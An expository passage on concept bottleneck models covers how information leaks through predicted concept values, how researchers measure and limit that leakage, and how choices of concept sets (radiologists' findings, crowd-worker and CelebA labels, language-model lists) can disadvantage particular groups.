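Researchers first suspected joint training, because it rewards the concept predictor for any information that improves the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the concept predictor without reference to the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that extra information could still reach the answer. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones. The true concept values were "no" for every image, so the model should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

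Information beyond the concepts gets through because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks slightly like a four gets a higher value than one that looks nothing like it, so the values preserve part of the arrangement of the data. In this case, the value for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone distinguished odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

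*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect with clusters of points designed so that the concept was useless for predicting the answer. The model was right 86% of the time with continuous concept values, but did no better than chance with yes-or-no values. Yes-or-no values also discard legitimate uncertainty, and in another arrangement, where doubt about the concept was the clue to the answer, using them reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, turned each output into a yes or no, and averaged the votes. This restored accuracy to 95.2% where doubt was informative and left it at chance where the concept was useless.

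Havasi and colleagues also proposed yes-or-no concepts in 2022, along with an autoregressive version. This version predicts the concepts one after another, so each can depend on those before it. In Park's comparison on the bird photographs, it was 69.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for a plain yes-or-no model.

### Why a missing concept encourages leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. If the biopsy contains any sign of spread, training can improve the recommendations by encoding that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases that information, so the recommendation may change for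 a reason unrelated to the grade.

A concept set has *completeness* if the input provides no information about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide, or $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$. When a set is incomplete, training can reward leakage of the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a model that had to predict whether at least two were true. They gave the model only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the answer when they agree, but leave both answers equally likely when they differ. This limits the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, to 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept outputs also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Such gaps in a concept set may also affect one group more than another.

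Leakage can also occur when the concept set is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either was present. When $\lambda$, the weight on concept accuracy, was 1, the predicted values for one concept already varied with the other concept and with the answer. When $\lambda$ was 0.01, the distribution of these values resembled that of the answer more than that of the concept. Parisini and colleagues also list an overly simple label predictor as a cause of leakage, because the concept predictor then has to perform part of the label predictor's computation.

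### Measuring leakage

To compare models, Parisini and colleagues turned both definitions into scores. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) takes the excess information $\Delta_i$, counts it as zero if it is negative, and divides it by the total uncertainty about the answer, $H(Y)$:

$$\Delta_i = I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y), \qquad \text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(\Delta_i, 0)}{H(Y)}.$$

In the knee example, the score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. A similar score compares pairs of predicted concepts with pairs of true ones. Parisini and colleagues found that these scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how models responded to interventions.

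A low CTL score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model, each from a single training run. The energy-based model scores low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts cannot leak information into the answer.

The score also examines one concept at a time. In the fifty-concept example, a little random noise could hide each difference of 0.04, though all fifty together would still reveal the patient's sex. Errors can hide leakage as well, since a predictor that loses some information about the spur and adds some about sex may show no excess. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by asking what all the predicted values together add once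 the true ones are known:

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C},C).$$

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. In artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate fell in nearly every set-up as they reduced the leakage. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. How well the method works on real data is not yet known.

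Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, devised a score called LEAK that needs no estimate of mutual information. They rank the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the predicted values and the other the true ones. The weakest concepts should be of little use, so a classifier that does well on their predicted values must be using something else. With $F_1^{\text{pred}}$ and $F_1^{\text{true}}$ for the two classifiers' accuracy scores, the measure is

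$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\left(F_1^{\text{pred}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\, 0\right),$$

where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1.

In one test, models predicted the recorded gender of celebrities in photographs, a protected attribute, using 39 other attributes as concepts, such as hair colour and glasses. A standard CBM trained on human concept labels had a leakage score of 0.41, with "big lips" and "bald" apparently leaking most. The score was 0.53 for a label-free CBM and 0.92 for a model with concept labels from Grounding DINO. Even with all 39 concepts included, the predicted concept values revealed more about gender than the true labels did, so some of the information came from outside the concept set.

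Part of this may be harmless detail. Lip size varies by degree, but a yes-or-no label discards that variation. A predicted value that tracked lip size accurately would reveal more about gender than the label does, while keeping the concept's meaning. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because on the bird photographs the label-free CBM scored 0.01 and the standard CBM 0.10, although the label-free model's concepts were much less accurate.

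### Ways to limit it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way CBMs are defined. Training requires the value for a concept to be enough to predict that concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

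They add the missing requirement as a penalty to keep $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$ small for each concept $j$, where $Z_j$ is the model's internal value for that concept. In practice, training pulls this value towards 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise. In the knee example, this would pull the values for men and women with a spur towards the same number, and the noise would obscure any remaining difference.

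Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise task leakage instead. Their training loss includes the squared difference between how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer and how much the true concept does. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, the values for "athletic performance" initially differed between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics should involve more athletics than the others. These differences almost disappeared during training. The penalty cut task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%.

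However, this penalty compares only amounts of information. In the knee example, a value that revealed the patient's sex and nothing about the spur would carry one bit about the grade, the same amount as the true spur. The penalty would then be zero, and only the concept loss would prevent this substitution.

Moreau and colleagues compared their full method with independent training, which trains the label predictor without any predicted values. Their method also replaces each concept's weight with a learned curve, a change that by itself reduced leakage by 30%. The table gives their results with the smaller of two networks.

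| Model | News topics, accuracy | News topics, CTL | 15 bird species, accuracy | 15 bird species, CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 90.6% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 91.0% | 0.212 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| Independent CBM | 86.6% | 0.028 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Leakage penalty and curves | 90.6% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On news topics the method removed nearly all measured leakage without reducing performance. On birds it scored 12 points lower than a model without concepts, while independent training scored 25 points lower. With the larger network, however, the method leaked more on birds than independent training did (0.045 against 0.025). Independent training leaves the extra information in the predicted values, as its CTL indicates, but gives the label predictor no opportunity to learn how to use it.

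Yes-or-no concepts seem to reduce accuracy less. In Park's experiments, they lowered it by 0.3 points on birds, which is within the variation between runs, and by 0.8 and 1.3 points on two collections of everyday images. Those models had at least 112 concepts, and the loss may be larger with a short list. In the example where doubt was informative, nearly half of all answers expressed doubt.

Researchers also disagree about how well yes-or-no concept values prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with such values and independent training can't leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal of information about the images. Rounding to yes or no also doesn't remove the concept predictor's errors. If spurs are equally common in both sexes but the predictor reports them in 40% of women and 20% of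 men, the rounded value is still correlated with the patient's sex. Independent training doesn't reward such errors, but biased concept labels or unrepresentative images can still produce them.

Interventions are a practical way to check for leakage, because entering true concept values should improve a model that relies on its concepts. In one of Park's tests, entering 50 true values raised the accuracy of a model with yes-or-no concept values from 87% to 89%, but lowered a label-free CBM's from 87% to 78%. Leakage would explain the drop, but so would a mismatch of scale, since a label-free CBM never learns from yes-or-no values.

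### Side channels

In a model with a *side channel*, the label predictor receives some further function $\psi(x)$ of the input alongside the concepts, so the answer becomes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$. With a linear label predictor, the score is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j \hat{c}_j + \sum_m v_m \psi_m(x),$$

where the last sum has no names attached.

Letting information bypass the concepts recovers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, but the named contributions no longer add up to the score, and the gap may be larger for some groups than for others. The bypass is easier to audit than leakage, which hides extra information under the name of a seemingly harmless concept. An auditor can at least calculate the unnamed contribution for each person and compare its average between groups, though this won't reveal what the contribution represents.

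A side channel may not draw the extra information away from the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their two-concept model a spare unit for the missing third concept, but the unit did not reliably learn it, and the named concepts still leaked. CT-CBM uses a side channel during training and removes it afterwards. In tests by Moreau and colleagues, its CTL on news topics was 0.244, higher than the label-free model's. On a second news dataset, its accuracy fell as the researchers entered true concept values.

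### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Concept sets are almost always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage cannot use some of the information needed for the task. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 unnamed units as a side channel reached 73.3%.

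Leakage is *benign*, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone, and write $U$ for all the residual parts together. *Sufficiency* requires that the residual supply what the concepts lack, $I(Y;U \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. *Localization* requires that what a concept says about the answer stay in the part that interventions change:

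$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid U_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that sets every concept to its true value during training and penalises wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)\big].$$

Several leaky models that had stopped responding to interventions responded well after training with this loss. The hybrid's concepts were about as accurate as those of the independent CBM (AUC 0.937 and 0.939). On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way as the independent CBM, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is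 better than the same partial explanation of a poor one. But the comparison covers only the largest weights. The 500 unnamed units may each have a small weight and still contribute a great deal together, as the gain of 26 points suggests.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when concepts are missing, but that inter-concept leakage is always undesirable.

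Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may exploit misleading correlations in ways that violate fairness, but sets this concern aside because it applies to neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose a CBM over an ordinary network to see the reasons for its decisions. The two conditions also do nothing to keep a protected attribute out of the residual.

In the knee example, a biased model can be ideal by these criteria. Suppose the model now stores the patient's sex in the residual, separately from the spur. The spur and sex together are enough to predict the recorded grade, so sufficiency holds exactly. The spur still provides its one bit of information about the grade, so localization holds too. The added loss is zero, whereas a model that ignored sex would be a quarter of a grade off for everyone.

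Correcting the concepts removes the bias if sex is hidden in the decimals of the concept scores, but not if it is in the residual. In the first case, a radiologist who sets the spur to 1 erases the difference between 0.62 and 0.58, and the man and the woman get the same grade. In the second, the same correction leaves the residual unchanged. Even if she corrected every concept for every patient, the women would still be graded half a grade lower than the men, with the same reasons shown on the screen.

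Leakage need not reduce accuracy or spoil interventions, and a model that misses half the answers can also harm people. But calling leakage benign would require a further condition, such as $I(U;A \mid C) \approx 0$ for a protected attribute $A$, meaning that the residual $U$ adds almost no information about group membership beyond what the concepts $C$ already provide. This condition conflicts with sufficiency whenever group membership helps to predict the recorded answer. It would also exclude from the residual a genuine medical sign that is more common in one sex. Adding that sign to the concept set would keep the information and let doctors see how much weight the model gives it.

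## Who chooses the concepts, and what the choice assumes

A concept bottleneck model can use a medical sign explicitly only if someone has included it in the model's list of concepts. For a knee model, that list came from radiologists' working standards. Other developers have taken concepts from descriptions by paid crowd workers, from a language model, from captions on the web, or from patterns inside a trained network. Each method includes some people's knowledge and excludes other people's, often for practical reasons unrelated to fairness.

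### Concepts as measurements

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply a long-standing approach from the social sciences to computer systems. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Measuring it means choosing observable properties that seem related to it and making assumptions about how they relate to it. Income is a common measure of socioeconomic status, but it would underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income.

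That measure lacks *content validity* because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation, which are also part of the construct. A measure can also lack *discriminant validity*, meaning it captures something other than its construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models used in American hospitals to select patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost. Costs reflect access to care as well as need, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

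A concept set should cover everything the answer depends on, so leaving out a relevant sign is a failure of content validity. A single concept can also measure something besides what it names, as "attractive" partly measures gender if annotators apply it more readily to women.

Completeness, as defined earlier, doesn't guarantee content validity, because it is measured against the recorded answer. The knee findings are nearly complete for the recorded grade, but they can still omit whatever the grade omits. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same problem in criminal justice. Scores that predict reoffending from arrest records would agree well with one another, but that agreement would give a false sense of security because all the scores are based on arrests rather than crimes.

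Even height, which seems easy to observe, shows how measurement errors can follow group lines. With a ruler, errors are mostly random and cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, both sexes exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. For a concept label $\tilde{c}$, a true value $c$ and a person in group $A$, the general form is

$$\tilde{c} = c + b_A + \varepsilon,$$

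where $\varepsilon$ is random error and $b_A$ an error that the whole group shares. Collecting more labels of the same kind averages away $\varepsilon$ and leaves $b_A$ as it was.

Bowker and Star (1999) argue in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from disease codes to apartheid's racial categories, that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but call it an ethical choice. The reasons behind a category can be mundane. The original International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because that was how many fitted on the census sheets of the time. At an American health insurer, doctors wanted fine categories so that they could bill for each procedure, while data-entry staff wanted a few broad ones. People tend to forget such compromises once a system is in use. Choosing a concept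 set involves similar compromises, for instance over the labelling budget or the number of examples needed for training.

### Professional standards and the rarity filter

Radiologists supplied both the list of concepts and their labels for the knee model. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded 18 findings in addition to the overall grade. According to Koh and colleagues, two expert readers judged the grade and the joint space, and a third stepped in for certain disagreements. A single reader judged everything else.

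Except for joint space, the study recorded these findings only for participants who had reached at least grade 2, the usual threshold for arthritis on an X-ray, in one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero for everyone else, following an earlier study of racial and socioeconomic differences in knee pain. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that a radiologist saw no spur or that no radiologist recorded whether there was one. Anyone whose disease did not register on the standard scale is also recorded as having none of these findings.

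Koh and colleagues then dropped every finding that was absent in at least 95% of the training data. This removed 8 of the 18: bone cysts at four sites, calcium deposits in the cartilage on both sides of the joint, and worn-away bone at two sites. They dropped these findings because there were too few positive examples to learn from, and because including them made the predicted grade less accurate.

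The rule doesn't mention groups, but it can still affect one group more than others. For example, with invented numbers, a sign might appear in 25% of a group that makes up 16% of the data, and in nobody else. It would then appear in $0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.04$, or 4% of all cases. Because it is absent in the other 96%, the filter would remove it, even though it describes the knees of a quarter of the group.

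More generally, if the group's share of the data is $s$ and the sign's frequency is $p_A$ inside the group and $p_B$ outside it, the filter removes the sign whenever

$$s\,p_A + (1-s)\,p_B \le 0.05.$$

The filter removes a sign found only in the group when $p_A \le 0.05/s$. If the group's share is 16%, the filter keeps the sign only if it occurs in more than 31% of the group. A sign found only in the other 84% needs to occur in just 6% of them. If a group makes up 5% of the data or less, the filter removes a sign found only in that group even if every member has it.

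Filling in zeros for people nobody examined makes this worse. If half the X-rays belong to such people, a sign that radiologists found in 9% of the knees they assessed appears in only 4.5% of the data.

Applying the threshold within each group would keep the sign in the illustration, though it would still be hard to learn. In a training set of 21,340 observations, the size that Koh and colleagues had, 4% is about 850 X-rays, many of them from repeat visits by the same patients. But the loss of accuracy that justified the filter was also averaged over everyone, and a group with 16% of the data has only 16% of the weight in that average.

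### Crowd workers and the majority vote

The bird photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes. For each photograph, one crowd worker with no expertise in birds judged whether an attribute applied, and workers looking at the same species might choose "red" or "rufous" for the same belly color. Koh and colleagues smoothed out these differences by taking the majority vote within each species. They then kept the 112 attributes that the vote assigned to at least 10 of the 200 species, again a threshold of 5%.

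The vote assumes that birds of one species look alike. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes false, because in some species males look different from females, or young birds from adults. Suppose 60% of the photographs of a species show black males and 40% show brown females. The vote then records every female as black, and adding voters would not change the result, because each photograph was already labelled correctly. If the test labels come from the same vote, a model that correctly predicts a female's brown wings will be marked wrong.

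### From "Attractive Woman" to "Big Nose"

The choice of concepts becomes a social matter when the images show faces. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) drew up 65 "describable" attributes to help a computer decide whether two photographs show the same person. The list included glasses and hair colour, but also "Chubby", "Nose Size", "Attractive Woman" (with no equivalent for men) and four labels for race or ethnicity: Asian, Black, Indian and White.

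Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the images that showed an attribute. Three workers did each job, and Kumar and colleagues used only the labels on which all three agreed. They collected over 125,000 such labels in a month for less than $5,000. This rule produces clean training data, but it discards the faces people disagree about, so a contested judgement ends up looking like a settled fact. The classifier for "Attractive Woman" was right 81% of the time on images held back for testing. This may do no harm when the task is to tell whether two photographs show the same person, because any judgement that comes out the same for both is useful, even if it is unfair. In a CBM, the same attribute would become a stated reason for a decision about a person.

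*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a much larger dataset of about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities. Each photograph is labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Attractive", "Big Nose", "Double Chin", "Young" and "Male". The list includes "Pale Skin" but no longer includes race, so researchers can't use CelebA's own labels to check whether "Big Nose" is applied more often to one ethnic group.

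CelebA's makers state only that a professional labelling company did the work. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, citing the Hong Kong research group behind the dataset, that the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who had three months. It estimates that each made about 50 decisions a minute. It calls the result an awkward exercise in cross-cultural exchange, since the celebrities' looks and manner are strongly Western. These details show whose idea of an attractive face the dataset contains, though they don't prove that the labels lean in a particular direction. For *FACET*, a computer vision fairness benchmark (2023), the developers deliberately recruited annotators from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan.

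Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested how consistently people can apply these attributes. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the photographs. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images in CelebA and checked whether the original labels matched within each pair.

| Attribute | Photographs on which the two annotators disagreed | Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels |
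|---|---|---|
| High Cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% |
| Pointy Nose | 49.0% | 17.0% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| Big Nose | 28.6% | 6.8% |
| Black Hair | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two annotators agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 of the 40 attributes. On high cheekbones, their agreement was close to chance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, calls "attractive" and "big nose" highly subjective and black hair more objective, yet the annotators disagreed about black hair in almost a quarter of the photographs.

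CelebA's labels are much more consistent across duplicate images than the two annotators were with each other. The same worker may have labelled both copies, or the company may have given its workers unpublished rules. Either way, the labels seem to follow some standard for high cheekbones. The two outside annotators had only the attribute's name, as the reader of an explanation does, and they could not apply that standard consistently.

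A neural network can learn a standard like this, which other people may not share. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), a classifier predicted CelebA's "Attractive" label correctly for 80.3% of the validation images, while Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other on only 62.3% of the images they labelled. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but it suggests that high concept accuracy can reflect how well a model imitates particular labellers, and isn't evidence that anyone else understands the concept the same way.

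Attributes that people can apply consistently may still be labelled incorrectly. For the 12 most consistent ones, Wu and colleagues had two people settle on a correct value and compared it with CelebA's. Of the faces labelled bald, 43% were not, compared with an error rate of 0.4% among those labelled not bald. Three evaluators in *MAAD-Face* (2020) found CelebA's labels 85% accurate over all attributes. For "Attractive", however, accuracy can only mean that the evaluators shared the annotators' taste.

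*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) gives direct evidence that "Attractive" also captures gender. It grouped the other 39 attributes into seven clusters by how often they occur together. In six clusters, annotators had labelled faces perceived as female "Attractive" at a higher rate than faces perceived as male. The exception was the cluster that combines "Male" with facial hair, neckties, ageing and body size. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is a warning about discriminant validity. It is not proof, because no independent measure of attractiveness exists to show how large the difference should be.

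Debole and colleagues used 39 of these attributes, including "Attractive" and "Big Nose", as concepts to predict celebrities' recorded gender. An explanation of a linear model of this kind can be perfectly faithful to the model's arithmetic even when one of the terms is a snap judgement of somebody's looks.

### Lists written by language models

In a label-free CBM, a language model writes the list, but people choose the class names, the prompts and the filters. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* describes one such model, which recognises 200 activities, such as frying, in photographs of people. For each activity, GPT-3 listed key features and the things "most commonly seen" around it, as in the version described earlier, and also named a broader category.

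The filters were also much the same. The 30-character limit was followed by two filters that used cosine similarity, which compares the numerical representations of two phrases and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. These removed phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to the name of an activity, or above 0.9 to another concept. These three steps left 1,976 concepts. The last filter removed any concept that CLIP did not associate strongly enough even with its five best-matching images.

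A limit on concept length favours people who have short names for things. The radiologists' "joint space narrowing medial" has 28 characters and would pass, while the plain "narrowing of the inner joint space" has 34 and would not. The similarity filter can also merge concepts whose difference matters to specialists, such as a red belly and a rufous one.

The last filter is less likely to remove rare concepts than the one for knees, since five clear images out of 20,792 are enough. But CLIP must recognise the concept. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so an object that is common in some community but seldom photographed and captioned online may fail the filter, no matter how many of the training images contain it.

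Although the prompts mention no group, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that the answers can include stand-ins for a protected attribute. Its sample of 32 concepts includes "perfume" and "makeup brush" as well as "shovel" and "soccer ball". Deleting such concepts by hand takes time and can introduce the biases of whoever does it.

What is "most commonly seen" also depends on the place. Suppose the activity is marrying, and the language model lists a white dress, a church and a tiered cake. A photograph of a Hindu wedding with the bride in red would then match few of the concepts. The concept bottleneck model might still classify it correctly from "flowers" and "crowd", but its explanation would draw on fewer concepts for that couple than for others. The size of any such skew will depend on the language model and the wording of the prompt. Developers could measure it by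 requesting lists for specific countries and comparing them with the list they get when they name none.

For medical tasks, a language model may just repeat the professional standard. If asked how to recognise severe arthritis of the knee, it would probably list the findings in the textbooks, and its list would omit the same things as the radiologists' list.

Debole and colleagues point out the more basic problem that some generated concepts are irrelevant or can't be seen in an image, but still influence the model's decisions. An expert could replace the generated list in most of these models, but language models are attractive because they save the expert's time. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, note that language models could keep humans out of the process altogether.

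### Concepts from captions and from trained networks

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid writing a list of concepts for each task. They took about 20 million noun phrases from image captions, most of them from the web, and filtered them down to about 5 million. For each new image, their model retrieves the 2,048 phrases that best match it according to CLIP, then selects a few of these whose weighted sum comes close to CLIP's representation of the image.

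The vocabulary thus comes from everyone who wrote a caption, a far larger group than a panel of radiologists, but one limited to people who post and describe pictures. In a first test with the 312 bird attributes as the only available phrases, the method found the right concepts with 60% accuracy, compared with 72% for a CBM trained on human labels. Unlike the knee model, it produces new phrases and weights for each image, so two people with similar pictures could receive reasons in different words. This makes it harder to check whether similar cases get similar reasons.

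Another approach starts from the network. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, object that a list drawn up in advance assumes that the network has learned the concepts on it. They collect the network's activations for $n$ images in a matrix $A$ and look for a smaller set of recurring patterns $C$, with coefficients $U$ that record how strongly each pattern is present in each image:

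$$(U^*, C^*) = \arg\min_{U,C} \lVert A - UC^{\top} \rVert_F^2.$$

The expression on the right is the total squared error of the reconstruction. Each pattern is a concept with a number instead of a name. Concept 1985, for example, appears to be the blade of a chainsaw, because it matches a photograph of a chainsaw less closely when Schrodi and colleagues remove the blade. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, a model with 3,000 such concepts used only about 21 of them per image and was 79.0% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

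People shaped this list by picking the network, the images and the number of patterns, even though no expert or language model wrote it. The formula also favors common patterns, because it adds up errors over all images. A pattern that occurs in 4% of them can reduce the error only there, so when the number of patterns is limited, a common, moderately useful pattern can displace a rare, essential one. The rarity filter for knees has a similar effect, but here there is no record of what was left out.

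In the Discover-then-Name CBM, described by Debole and colleagues, CLIP names the concepts after they are discovered, so nobody can fix the vocabulary beforehand. Without a naming step, users have to work out what each pattern means. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) place significant trust in concepts that humans have labelled and regard those learned without labels as less trustworthy, because people have no control over them. The CelebA audits are a reason to qualify that view. Human labels let the developer choose a concept's name, but the name may not tell a reader how the labellers applied it.

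### Why good practice favours short lists

It would be easy to suggest putting everything on the list, but a long one has costs. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar work these out for a simple case, in which a linear model learns from $n$ examples with $d$ input dimensions, spread evenly in all directions. Let $R_b$ be the expected error of a model without concepts, and $|C|$ the number of concepts. The expected error with concepts is

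$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n\,(d-|C|)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_b + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the correct rule lies outside what the concepts can express. With 512 dimensions, 100 examples and nothing missing ($\varepsilon = 0$), 50 concepts lower the expected error by about 18%, and 400 concepts by only 4%. The advice is therefore to find the smallest set that leaves $\varepsilon$ near zero. The penalty for a missing concept grows with the number of examples.

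This theory assumes one correct rule for the whole population. The usual way of choosing concepts undervalues those that matter only for some people. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest judging a candidate concept by how much information it adds about the answer once the other concepts are known. Suppose a concept adds half a bit for a group that makes up 16% of the data and nothing for everyone else. Its average contribution is $0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.08$ bits, so it ranks below a concept that adds 0.1 bits for everyone. A developer with room for one more concept would choose the second, although the first is five times as informative for that group.

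Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also expect human concepts to be largely free of misleading associations, because humans have seen such a varied world. That may be true of concepts like wheels and wings, but it fits "Attractive" poorly, since the people who applied that label in CelebA were all aged 20 to 30 and came from one country.

### Whether a list can be disputed

Naming the concepts lets people criticise the choice, so the criticisms above also count in favour of concept sets. An ordinary neural network trained on CelebA's photographs might rely on something close to "Attractive" or "Big Nose" without anyone knowing. Researchers could audit CelebA's labels because the attributes had names, and a radiologist who reads the knee model's ten concepts can notice that bone cysts aren't among them.

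Bowker and Star give examples of people changing a classification once they could see it. The American Psychiatric Association stopped listing homosexuality as an illness in its diagnostic manual after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied it directly. In 1997, after a campaign that included a march on Washington, the US government began to let people choose more than one race on official forms. People still disagreed about the categories they could see. Several civil rights groups opposed the new option, and feminist psychotherapists argued bitterly over whether the diagnostic manual should include premenstrual syndrome. But in each case there was an entry to argue about and an organisation that could change it.

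The argument is strongest when the list is short and the people it affects are organised. Hardly anyone will read 1,976 phrases, let alone 5 million, and Bowker and Star themselves count boredom among the main obstacles to examining a classification. An entry's name can also hide its problems. For example, two people may disagree about which faces have "High Cheekbones", which isn't obvious from the name.

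Leaving out a concept is harder to dispute than including one, because a list doesn't show what its makers considered and rejected. An expert may notice that a concept is missing but won't know whether the reason was medical judgement, a shortage of examples or a limit on length. Koh and colleagues published the threshold they used and the names of the eight findings they dropped, so a radiologist who thinks bone cysts matter for some patients knows which rule to challenge.

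## What a missing concept does to one group

Leaving bone cysts off a list of concepts does no harm if the other concepts already provide the same information about the outcome. Otherwise the model loses information, and when cysts are more common in one group, the resulting errors differ between groups. A short calculation gives the minimum error that one of the groups must have.

Take all the people who share one particular set of concept values, such as a slightly narrowed joint and no bone spur. Some belong to group A and the rest to group B. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average true outcomes in the two groups, and suppose that $\mu_A$ is larger by $D$. A label predictor that reads only the concepts gives all these people the same answer, $f$. Its average errors are $e_A = \mu_A - f$ and $e_B = \mu_B - f$, and subtracting one from the other removes $f$:

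$$e_A - e_B = \mu_A - \mu_B = D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |e_A| + |e_B| \ge D.$$

If the sizes of two errors add up to at least $D$, at least one of them must be $D/2$ or larger. Any rule that uses only the concepts is therefore off by at least $D/2$ on average for one of the groups, however flexible it is and however much data it was trained on.

An answer halfway between the two averages would split the error evenly, but training usually favours the larger group. A rule that minimises the squared error predicts the average over everyone with those concept values. If group A's share of them is $s$, then

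$$f = s\,\mu_A + (1-s)\,\mu_B, \qquad e_A = (1-s)\,D, \qquad e_B = -s\,D.$$

With a share of 16%, group A's average error is $0.84D$, about five times the size of group B's.

The argument assumes that the label predictor receives identical values for both groups. Leakage or a side channel can break this assumption. The argument also requires both groups to include cases with the same concept values, since a rule can treat knees with a spur differently from knees without one.

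Finally, $D$ must be a difference in the true outcome. In the earlier example, doctors graded women lower than men with the same findings. The records were therefore biased, and the "error" of a model that used only the spur moved the women's grades in the right direction.

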